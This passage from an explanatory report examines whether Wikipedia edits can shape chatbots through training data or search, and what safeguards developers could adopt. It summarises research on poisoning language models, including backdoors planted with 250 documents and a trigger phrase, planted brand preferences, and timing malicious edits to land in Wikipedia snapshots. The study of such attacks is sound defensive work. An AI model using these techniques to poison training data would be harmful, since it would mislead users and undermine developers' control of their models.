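For the third test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the campaign's 118 passages and another on the 118 random ones. They then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on the campaign's text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
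|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the campaign's text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 32% improvement, compares 8.4 with 12.4. Compared with the original model's 11.9, the improvement is 29%. The copy that learned from random Wikipedia text improved by 26% on text of that kind. Models get better at predicting whatever kind of text they have learned from, so the improvement is not specific to the campaign's writing.

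The two copies may simply have become better at predicting the exact passages they were trained on. The paper's abstract refers to "held-out" text, meaning text kept out of training, but its methods section describes testing both copies on the same two sets of passages they had learned from. If the methods section is accurate, the 8.4 partly measures memorisation.

### What a fairer comparison would need

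The clean test of premise 4 would train two copies of a model on data that differs only in the edit, using the articles' earlier versions as controls. Brazilek and colleagues decided against these controls because they would mention the same companies and overlap with the subject of the edits. But that overlap makes the comparison fair. If an article already mentioned a supermarket's egg policy before the campaign edited it, the campaign is responsible only for the difference between the two versions. For future work, the researchers suggest comparing the edits with animal welfare text by other writers, which would help to separate the effect of the campaign's wording from that of the subject.

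The paper acknowledges that none of the three methods involved reading a chatbot's answers. A model that has got better at predicting sentences about the company's broken promises on eggs might still praise the company, or never mention eggs when someone asks where to buy groceries. It would take still more evidence to show that the model believed something new and relied on it in other tasks.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who supplied their editing records. Brazilek is at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, where the group did the research, and Navas is independent. The paper discloses its authors' affiliations with animal welfare organisations, and it presents Wikipedia editing as a cheap tactic that a few hundred more edits would strengthen. These affiliations are a good reason for an independent group to repeat the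 work with better controls, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

### The dilution calculation

The step from a tiny fine-tuned model to ChatGPT depends on an argument about dilution. A large model learns from far more text, so each document should matter less. Brazilek and colleagues estimate the loss as

dilution = N_large / (w × e × N_small)

where N_large and N_small are the amounts of pretraining text for a leading model and for their small one, w is the extra weight that developers give Wikipedia, and e is the number of times the model goes through the text. With 15 trillion tokens for the large model, 1 trillion for the small one, and 3 for both w and e, the result is about 1.7. The paper then puts the real dilution at 2 to 5 times without explaining the change.

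The value of 9 for w × e is questionable. Developers often give a source extra weight by repeating it, so multiplying w by e can count the same repetitions twice. Not all developers repeat Wikipedia, either. Olmo 3's pretraining used each token of its Wikipedia text 0.68 times on average, and with that number the paper's formula gives a dilution of 22.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares the wrong amounts of text. The effects that MAGIC and the fine-tuning test measured did not come from 1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They came from a short extra stage of training in which the campaign had written half of the passages, or all of them. A fair calculation has to start from that mixture. The paper doesn't give the passages' lengths, so suppose that they average 300 tokens and that a leading model sees each one nine times:

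118 × 300 × 9 = 318,600 tokens

318,600 / 15 trillion ≈ 1 / 47 million

The campaign's share falls from one half to about one part in 47 million, or roughly 24 million times smaller. If the passages averaged 1,000 tokens, the share would become about 7 million times smaller.

The effect isn't necessarily 24 million times weaker in a large model, because a text's influence needn't be proportional to its share of the training data. A model can learn a rare fact from a few mentions if nothing contradicts it. But nobody can estimate the effect on a leading chatbot by dividing this experiment's result by 2 or 5. The claim that the edits have already shaped such chatbots is a guess, and it assumes that the edits were in place when developers copied Wikipedia.

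Brazilek and colleagues add that newspapers, trade magazines and charities report the same broken promises, so the edits are part of a larger body of text from which models learn the same thing. This is probably true, but it weakens the case for the edits, because the Wikipedia passage changes little if a model would have learned about the eggs from the trade press anyway.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

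Other research challenges the idea that a set of documents' influence depends on its share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training text. These documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

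The backdoor failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this second backdoor.

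The animal-welfare campaign edited 115 Wikipedia pages. If a developer showed a model each page five times, as OLMo 2's developers did with Wikipedia in one version, the model would have 575 exposures to the edited pages. That is well over 250, though the result may not apply to Wikipedia edits.

But a hidden trigger is much easier to teach than a changed belief. The trigger phrase hardly ever appears elsewhere, so the 250 documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it, and more clean text doesn't contradict them. Other text about a well-known subject can contradict a false claim about it. In the example of the Varnholt Dam and the thousand news stories, every further story would give the model more evidence against the false claim.

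Giving a model a false belief takes more text than planting a backdoor, because a belief has to affect answers to questions that nobody wrote in advance. Souly and colleagues' backdoored models had to behave normally until the trigger appeared. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to produce a false belief, though they were fine-tuning a finished model, not training one from scratch.

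The contrast is weaker for obscure subjects. If little has been written about a dam outside Wikipedia, its name works somewhat like a trigger phrase, because the training data contains few other examples of what follows it. The finding by Souly and colleagues may therefore apply better to a little-known local politician than to a war. This is an inference, because they tested no factual claims.

Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, cautions in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that getting documents into the training data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they needed. Wikipedia makes this easier in one respect, because many developers are known to train on it, but other editors may remove an attacker's text before it is collected.

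### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues tried to give models something closer to an opinion, a preference for one company over its rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 short question-and-answer passages favouring the first company into ordinary web text, at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of all tokens. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, then gave them instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. These examples contained no biased text.

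To measure the preference, they took 20 new passages for each pair and checked how often the model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the chosen company than to the same version with the names swapped. With a neutral model, this would happen half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the biased text added to that rate, compared with a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning.

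| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% biased text | 0.01% biased text | 0.1% biased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 18.6, then 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 20.1, then 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 19.6, then 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 20.7, then 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 19.0, then 2.6 |

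Before instruction tuning, even the lowest rate shifted the larger models by about 11 points, but little of that shift remained afterwards. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lowest rate, the smallest kept 60% and the largest about 21%. Some of the remaining shift may be noise, since the largest model ended up with a stronger preference at the middle rate than at the highest.

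At a fixed rate, larger models also saw more biased text in total, because Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per parameter. Converting the rates into amounts makes the results much more regular:

65 million × 40 × 0.01% = 260,000 biased tokens, a shift of 9.5 points

709 million × 40 × 0.001% ≈ 284,000 biased tokens, a shift of 11.1 points

The second model is 11 times as large, and the biased share of its text was a tenth as high. Yet roughly ten times as much biased text shifts both models by about the same amount, 18.6 points in the smaller and 17.6 in the larger. So the number of biased tokens seems to matter more than their share here too, at least before instruction tuning. This makes dilution less of an obstacle than the 24 million figure might suggest.

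The amounts are still large compared with a Wikipedia edit. The smallest dose in the experiment was 26,000 tokens, which added 3 points before tuning and 1.8 after it. A 300-token passage that a developer shows a model five times comes to 1,500 tokens, about a seventeenth of the smallest dose. On these numbers, a single edit about a well-known company would have very little effect.

The format of the biased text also made a difference. Most of the results come from passages laid out like a chat between a user and an assistant, which Wikipedia articles don't resemble. When Graf and colleagues removed the chat labels, leaving ordinary prose, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 afterwards. The test can't show whether the tuning erased the preference or only stopped the model from showing it in chat-style answers.

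The tested models were too small to be useful chatbots, and brand preferences are a narrow kind of opinion. The trend may not hold for today's leading models, which are hundreds of times larger and are trained for much longer after pretraining. If it did, instruction tuning would remove almost all of a preference learned this way.

### Whether planted text gets into the data

These experiments all begin with text that is already in the training data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* how malicious text could get there from Wikipedia. A snapshot can preserve the text even if volunteers remove it from the live article soon afterwards. This finding does not show what a model would learn from the text.

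Graf and colleagues criticised earlier work for not checking whether planted text would survive developers' filters. They checked this for comments on ordinary websites and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts, or 1 in 750, would end up in training text. Most pages have no comment section, and the filters remove most of those that do. An edit in a Wikipedia snapshot is far more likely to end up in training text. Olmo 3's developers kept nearly two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles they had collected.

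Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on several kinds of planted text, the rewriting destroyed nearly all the gibberish but kept about 65% of the claims that one company was better than another. Rewriting is therefore less likely to accidentally remove a believable opinion than a backdoor, although the opinion is harder to teach to a model.

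### Live chatbots before and after an edit

The most direct test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions before and after someone edits the relevant article. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this kind. The closest evidence comes from accidents and from false claims planted elsewhere on the web.

On 12 August 2026, an editor rewrote the opening of the Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to claim that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* traces the episode through the page's revision history. The edit appeared at 09:47 UTC, and a volunteer reverted it at 10:29. At 12:36 someone posted a screenshot of Google's information panel, which gave a date of death but still described Altman as OpenAI's current chief executive. Another account added the death date to Wikipedia again at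 12:39, after the screenshot, so the panel had probably taken the claim from the first edit. It was still showing the claim two hours after Wikipedia had corrected it.

Wikipedia's defences worked reasonably well. *The correction runs on a different clock*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, describes how automated tools flagged the edit and editors then restricted the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits. A Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told Business Insider that volunteers had reverted the false edits within 1 to 43 minutes. Faster reverts might not have helped. Poynter (2018) reported that in May 2018 someone listed "Nazism" among the California Republican Party's ideologies on Wikipedia. Another editor removed it within a minute, but Google had already copied it into its search results.

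In both cases the edit clearly caused the error, because no reliable source contained the same claim. But an information panel fills in fields such as "died" from stored data, whereas a chatbot reads pages and writes an answer. The OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, treats the panel as part of an AI system, but neither it nor any of the other reports establishes that a chatbot told anyone Altman was dead. A chatbot that had also found that morning's news might have detected the contradiction.

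Chatbots have repeated false claims planted on sites other than Wikipedia. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon presented them as true. Smithsonian Magazine describes an earlier case in which scientists invented a disease called bixonimania. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", and Gemini said that blue light caused it.

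A search for an invented disease finds only false sources, because no others exist. Chatbots did much better on false claims about events that journalists had covered. NPR reporters asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories, and checked the answers against fact-checks from the company NewsGuard (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". None of these tests involved a Wikipedia edit, but together they suggest that an edit is most likely to change a chatbot's answer when the search finds little else on the subject.

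The evidence on whether slanted but accurate text affects models is even weaker. In Search Engine Land, a reputation consultant describes a client whose Wikipedia article still listed old plagiarism claims as a "controversy" after they had been dismissed. The consultant warns that AI search can spread such material almost instantly. That is plausible, but the consultant's company is paid to repair reputations, and one client's story doesn't show what chatbots would have said without the Wikipedia article.

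A proper test would need a comparison group, because chatbots' answers change for other reasons, such as a software update or new reporting. Researchers could follow similar articles that nobody had edited and calculate

effect = (after − before, for edited articles) − (after − before, for unedited articles)

Suppose the share of answers that mention a fact rises from 10% to 45% for the edited articles and from 10% to 20% for the others. The edits then account for 25 percentage points of the 35-point rise.

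Campaigners who add only accurate, sourced text could run such a test without putting anything false on Wikipedia, as researchers did in 2015 when they added true facts to senators' biographies. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians might list 200 edits they already planned to make, choose half at random to make now, and leave the rest for a year. With search switched on, the chatbot's answers would show the effect of retrieval within days or weeks. With search switched off, they shouldn't change until the developer released a model trained on a snapshot of Wikipedia from that year. Because the snapshot would contain only the first half of the edits, a difference between the two groups would measure the effect of training on a commercial chatbot, even if its developer published nothing about its data. With 100 articles in each group and one answer for each, a gap of about 14 percentage points or more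 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

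## Safeguards developers could adopt

AI developers can guard against misleading Wikipedia edits when they prepare training text or when a chatbot answers a question. Premise 5, that developers don't correct for manipulated text, depends on how well they do this. Most safeguards would be fairly easy to build, because Wikipedia keeps a public history of almost every change. But a check that stops a falsehood lasting a few days usually lets through one that a group has defended for years.

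### Making the copy harder to time

Someone who knows when a Wikipedia snapshot will be taken can edit just beforehand. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that official snapshots of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and that the process was regular enough to usually predict within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They also found that about 32% of reverts between January 2021 and June 2022 took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that about 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot, though blocks and limits on rapid editing would make this hard to do on a large scale. Of 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable, including one where the figure was 25.3%.

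The researchers proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles into each snapshot in a random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit a given article. A false sentence that lasts an hour has about a 1 in 720 chance of being there at a random moment in a 30-day month. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot back until editors have had time to review recent changes, then remove from it any changes they revert. The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia acknowledged it.

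A developer can download a snapshot, wait a few weeks and then check the revision histories for reverts, all without Wikimedia's help. The wait need not delay the model much, since preparing and training a large model takes months anyway, but it is useless without the check. Olmo 3's developers used a snapshot more than two years old, but its age did not remove falsehoods that were in the articles when it was copied.

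### Keeping only text that has lasted

Under a stricter rule, developers would use only wording that has stayed in an article for a set time. According to Mantzarlis, the sockpuppets' rewrite of the page on Amish Shah, the Arizona candidate, stayed up in some form for 17 days. If a developer copied Wikipedia at one random moment in each 30-day period, and the 17 days fell within one period, the chance of copying the rewrite would be 17/30, or about 57%. Requiring wording to have survived for 30 days would reduce that chance to zero.

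For text that stands for L days, and a rule that requires d days,

expected number of copies that include it = (L − d) / 30

or zero if L is less than d. The table applies this to four cases.

| Text | Time in the article | No rule | 7-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A month" in the Varnholt Dam article | 9 days | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rewrite of Shah's page | 17 days | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0 |
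| False claim about John Seigenthaler | About 4 months | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Croatian description of Jasenovac as a labour camp | About 3 years | 36.5 | 36.3 | 35.5 |

The 30-day rule filters out text that volunteers fix within a month but does little about the rest. It would let through wording that a captured edition's administrators have protected for years, and most of what banned editors left behind on the English edition. Someone who knows the rule can also get around it by writing something unremarkable enough to last five weeks.

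The rule also delays true corrections. Birch changed "a month" to "a day" on 6 March, and the new wording wouldn't qualify until 5 April. The delay hardly matters for a model released a year later, but the developer still has to choose what to include in a snapshot taken between those dates. Deleting every recent sentence would leave the dam article with no date for when the operator knew. Restoring the version from before the dispute is better, but a new article, such as one about last week's earthquake, has no earlier version.

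Software that ignores additions until they have lasted 30 days would need to treat deletions the same way. The rewrite of Shah's page added material about socialism and removed a description of him as a moderate Democrat. A rule that tested only additions would keep out the new material but would not restore the old description.

An editor could also abuse the rule to keep a true sentence they dislike out of training data. If each revert restarts the waiting period, removing the sentence once every four weeks would exclude it indefinitely, with only 13 reverts a year. A safer rule would require the sentence to have been in place for, say, 27 of the last 30 days.

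Wikipedia already has a similar rule for search engines. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that articles less than 90 days old stay out of search indexes unless a volunteer has reviewed them. It suggests developers could use the same marker to decide whether to train on an article. This would keep out some hoaxes, but it wouldn't have affected Shah's page, because the marker applies only to new articles, not to new text in old ones.

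### What Wikimedia tells developers about each edit

Wikimedia Enterprise is the Wikimedia Foundation's service for companies that use its content in bulk. It sends what it calls credibility signals with every article. The main ones are:

| Signal | What the developer receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Who may edit the article, and until when | Each edition protects its own pages |
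| Editor | The account's age, number of edits and special rights | Experienced editors can also slant articles |
| Maintenance tags | Counts of warnings about neutrality, missing citations, unclear text and outdated text | English edition only |
| Breaking news | Whether the article concerns a major news event | Says nothing about accuracy |
| Revert risk | The estimated probability that editors will undo the edit | Predicts reverts, not errors |

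Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says the signals aren't filters, rankings or judgements about accuracy, so developers have to decide what to do with them. Companies that use the service receive the signals automatically, but the documentation doesn't name any AI developer that uses them to filter training text.

Revert risk scores come from a machine-learning model that the Foundation runs for most language editions. The documentation suggests that a cautious company could wait for the next revision when the score is high. In a sample record from Wikimedia Enterprise, however, the model gave a 72% chance of being reverted to an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The editor, who had made 1,632 edits, described the change as an attempt to simplify one cell of a summary table. A developer who rejected everything above 50% would have discarded what sounds like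 routine tidying.

Undetected slant is a bigger problem, because a slanted edit can get a low score, as some did in Formisano and colleagues' study of politicians' pages. In a captured edition, accurate edits could even score higher than slanted ones. If Birch had corrected the Croatian article on Jasenovac in 2018, the administrators would probably have reverted the change, so a model that predicted reverts perfectly would have given the correction a high revert risk and the administrators' own text a low one.

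Wikipedia can be slow to lock disputed articles, and until an article is locked, a developer who relied on protection records would treat it as undisputed. ADL cites an estimate, compiled by Wikipedia users, that accounts without the required experience made about 13% of the edits to restricted articles on Israel and the Palestinians. ADL attributes this to delays in locking the pages.

Scores can also be missing. *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, an early 2026 entry in Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, covers adding the score to Wikidata, a sister database of facts such as dates of death. If the scoring service fails, the record goes out without a score, and a developer has to decide whether to wait or treat the record as safe.

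Developers could find disputes more directly by using revert histories. The controversy measure by Yasseri and colleagues flagged about 12,000 English articles in 2010. At an hour each, reviewing them would take 12,000 hours, about a year's work for six full-time staff, which a large developer could easily afford. The reviewers would find conspicuous disputes, but would probably miss a rewrite that few people noticed or an edition whose administrators had driven their opponents away.

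Instead of discarding flagged articles, a developer could train on them once and repeat only undisputed ones. Wikimedia Enterprise suggests that developers may want to show models Wikipedia several times, as the research group EleutherAI reportedly did with a collection called the Pile. On the same page, it explains that trust grows over several revisions and that one revision can't establish it, even if the most trusted editor made it. That is a good reason to repeat old, stable articles rather than recent changes.

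### Comparing editions and limiting copies

Comparing language editions is one of the few safeguards that could catch errors that have stayed in an article for a long time. Software could extract the main claims from each edition's article on the same subject and flag contradictions. In 2019, such software would have flagged the Croatian edition's description of Jasenovac.

A contradiction between editions shows only that something needs checking. If the developer follows the majority, large editions will overrule small ones, even when local editors have better sources. Translated articles can also agree because they repeat the same mistake. Checking takes a lot of work, too. If a comparison of editions were only as accurate as the AI check within the English edition, it would produce almost as many false alarms as real contradictions.

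ADL has suggested that Wikipedia itself could designate certain controversial articles as a "gold standard" and copy them across its language editions. This would help speakers of a language whose edition had been captured. But the editions could no longer serve as a check on one another for those articles, and whoever won a dispute over the standard version would determine the article's content in every language.

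Developers could limit repeated copies of a text, as Olmo 3's developers did, to help prevent a false sentence from gaining weight because many sites reproduce it. But removing duplicates could delete a corrected Wikipedia article and keep an outdated mirror. To avoid this, a developer could always prefer Wikipedia's own page to a mirror, and the most recently revised version to the most recently crawled one.

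Removing duplicate documents doesn't stop someone who spreads a claim across pages that are otherwise different. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication filter to their test of planted web comments, just as many comments survived, because each was on a page with its own article.

### Auditing a trained model

Data attribution could help a developer find the source of a questionable answer. If a model outputs the claim that the Varnholt operator had a month's warning, the developer could rank the training documents by their estimated influence on that answer and check the histories of any Wikipedia articles near the top. Brazilek and colleagues cite earlier findings that the most influential documents often aren't the ones that most obviously contain the information.

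They used Bergson, a free software library that includes both TrackStar and MAGIC. TrackStar can handle models with billions of parameters and collections of over 160 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens they assume a leading model is trained on, so a developer would probably have to search a selected part of the data. They demonstrated MAGIC only on a very small model and a few hundred passages. Other methods require training hundreds or thousands of models.

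Auditors also need to know which questions to ask. They can test a list of disputed subjects, but a minor politician with a slanted article won't be on it. A high attribution score shows that a passage may have influenced the answer, not that the passage is wrong. Developers could sensibly use attribution to find suspicious passages, then train two small models, one with those passages and one without, and compare their answers.

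The Allen Institute offers a simpler public tool, OLMoTrace, which finds parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It can show that a phrase came from a Wikipedia article or a mirror, but it won't find the source of a claim that the model has paraphrased.

### Choosing which revision a chatbot reads

A chatbot that searches the web could fetch the newest version of a Wikipedia article that has lasted for, say, an hour, rather than the latest version. This is possible because every saved version has its own permanent address. The false report of Sam Altman's death stood for 42 minutes before the first revert, so this rule would have excluded it. The German edition similarly shows ordinary readers, by default, the latest version that an experienced editor has checked for obvious vandalism.

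The waiting period delays real news. An hour's delay is acceptable for most subjects, but a month's delay would leave a chatbot describing a dead person as alive. The period should therefore be much shorter than in training. A period that short would not have helped someone who asked about Shah in the second week of the rewrite.

Developers could use a breaking-news flag to trigger a check for a second source. The Foundation's tool detects sudden bursts of editing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* describes a first version that would flag new entries for 24 hours. That version would have missed the false report in Altman's article, which was years old.

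Companies can also buy very fresh data. Wikimedia Enterprise's archived page *Enterprise-grade APIs for Search Engines, LLMs, Deep Learning & more* advertises hourly snapshots and a real-time feed. Faster updates spread both errors and corrections sooner. As the false report about Altman showed, a company that displays new edits quickly should act on reverts just as quickly.

Showing the revision date is even easier. A model could write "According to Wikipedia, as revised on 21 September" so that users know the text may be new. But the date of the latest revision can mislead, because the last edit may have only moved a comma. The date when the relevant sentence last changed would be more useful, and software can work it out from the revision history. Showing a date does not prevent errors, and many users will ignore it, but it makes the answer easier to check.

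### Reporting a dispute and checking other sources

When sources conflict, a chatbot could report both accounts. Models don't always do this without being told. Schuster and colleagues gave models two contradictory tables and let them answer that the question couldn't be settled. Most models usually chose one of the tables anyway. OLMo 2 32B gave the "can't be answered" option an average probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% when the tables had no named sources and 46% when they did. The study tested older open models choosing from fixed options, so current chatbots may behave differently.

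The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, says they should fairly describe significant views on contested subjects, particularly views supported by reliable sources. This closely resembles Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Under both, somebody still has to decide which sources are reliable and whether a disagreement is serious enough to mention.

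A chatbot that reports disputes too readily would also help manipulators. A group that can't get its version into an article could start an edit war or add a neutrality warning, and the chatbot would then describe a well-established fact as contested. The developer should look at the sources behind each version, not only at whether editors are arguing.

Checking Wikipedia against other sources helps if they are independent. Suppose Wikipedia and a newspaper each get 10% of dam collapses wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same collapse only 1% of the time. If the newspaper copies its accounts from Wikipedia, the figure rises to 10%, and checking the newspaper adds nothing. A chatbot should at least discard mirrors of Wikipedia and pages that credit it, though it can't always detect uncredited copying.

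Schuster and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that reduced models' tendency to favour repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. It worked even for kinds of source that weren't in the training data. Developers could combine it with the simpler step of removing duplicate search results.

### The call to deprioritise Wikipedia

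In March 2025, ADL said that search engines and AI developers "must deprioritize" Wikipedia's content on Jews, Israel and the Middle East conflict until Wikipedia had done far more about bias. It asked AI companies to:

- reconsider training on Wikipedia;
- leave out contentious subjects, and articles with a neutrality warning, unless they could verify the content;
- cite original sources, such as Reuters, instead of Wikipedia;
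- warn users that Wikipedia can be biased.

The ADL made a milder request in October 2026. Its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said that search and AI companies "should stop presenting contested framing as settled fact," according to Israel National News. A chatbot could do that by attributing claims to their sources, while still using Wikipedia.

ADL argues that if developers relied less on unreliable content, people would have less reason to manipulate it, since fewer people would see the result. This is plausible, though editors fought over articles long before chatbots existed. Developers can't avoid making editorial choices. A company that trains a model on Wikipedia five times has already decided to trust it, and training on it only once would be no more of an intervention than that.

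In a statement carried by ABC 17 News, the Wikimedia Foundation said ADL had misrepresented policies and enforcement that "effectively address" the issues in ADL's report. Tech for Palestine goes further and says it checked every claim in ADL's two reports and none survived scrutiny. That conclusion is too sweeping, because anyone can confirm from the public record that some of the edits ADL described took place. Tech for Palestine's point that ADL hasn't shown a single false fact is more serious, but true statements can still be selected or presented in a slanted way.

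The main objection to deprioritising Wikipedia is that the developer then makes the editorial decisions. The Signpost points out that Wikipedia logs its edits, discussions and administrative actions in detail. If an AI company decided that Wikipedia was unreliable on dam disasters, Birch might never learn of the decision, and would have no talk page to challenge it on and no panel to appeal to. This could make the process worse even if the company was right about the articles.

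Governments could also use such a system. Besides the talks between Israel and AI companies, Shlomit Lir's INSS paper suggests an international team to work on shared principles for labelling sources. Lir notes that claims of bias in articles about India and Hinduism have led to a government review and court proceedings in India. If complaints from one government are enough to downgrade a subject, other governments will expect the same, including those that imprison editors. Lir would require research to demonstrate bias first, but that would help only if the research were public and the company applied the same standard to everyone.

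ADL's wording is broad enough to cover articles on medieval Jewish philosophers as well as the one on Hamas. Leaving out only articles with neutrality warnings would be narrower, but editors add those warnings, so some of the editors ADL distrusts could help decide which articles reach the models.

A developer could answer much of the objection by publishing a list of downgraded subjects, the evidence for each decision, a date for reviewing it and a way to appeal. The law doesn't require this much. Developers who release general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most, but they don't have to state how much weight they gave each source on each subject.

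Flagging individual articles is easier to defend than downgrading a whole subject, because outsiders can reproduce the flags from Wikipedia's records. If the developer publishes the formula, Birch can work out why the dam article lost its extra weight and argue that the formula is wrong.

### Which substitute would be harder to manipulate

Original news reports are the most obvious substitute for a model that learns less from Wikipedia. Outsiders can't edit a Reuters story, and the agency has named journalists and a reputation to protect. But someone still has to choose which reports to use, and that choice can slant an answer as much as Wikipedia's editors can. News agencies also write little about most local politicians and old dams.

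A chatbot searching for news on an obscure subject may find sources worse than a manipulated Wikipedia page. During the same midterm campaign in which sockpuppets rewrote Shah's page, websites of unknown origin posed as local news and promoted Democratic candidates in key House races. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them, so a developer's choices can make a difference. Outsiders can't correct an anonymous website the way volunteers could restore Shah's page, and the site needn't keep a public record like the one that let a reporter link every change to an account.

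The web as a whole is also open to manipulation. Graf and colleagues estimate that comments planted across the web could reach about twice as large a share of training documents as Wikipedia supplies. At their estimated success rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. That is much more work than one Wikipedia edit, but no single community of volunteers would be watching all those pages.

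Some campaigns may already target the wider web. Tech for Palestine, a party to the dispute, alleges that Israel's 2026 propaganda budget includes a $46.5 million contract to make chatbots more favourable to Israel, and that a firm called Clock Tower X targets AI through web content. The size of a contract doesn't show that it worked. But if developers relied less on Wikipedia, money spent on other websites would buy more influence.

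Rival encyclopedias would concentrate control further. xAI controls Grokipedia, so it could change every article at once. Lir praises the articles on Zionism in Grokipedia and Justapedia, another rival, as balanced and factual, but also reports that Grokipedia's development has stalled in recent months, which makes it a poor basis for models that need current information.

Several established news organisations and academic works would be harder to manipulate together than one Wikipedia article on a heavily reported subject. But if the subject is obscure, the article may be the only source that has a public history and that strangers can correct. If a developer removed the article on a little-known political candidate, for example, the chatbot could be left with the candidate's own website, an opponent's advertisements and a fake local newspaper.
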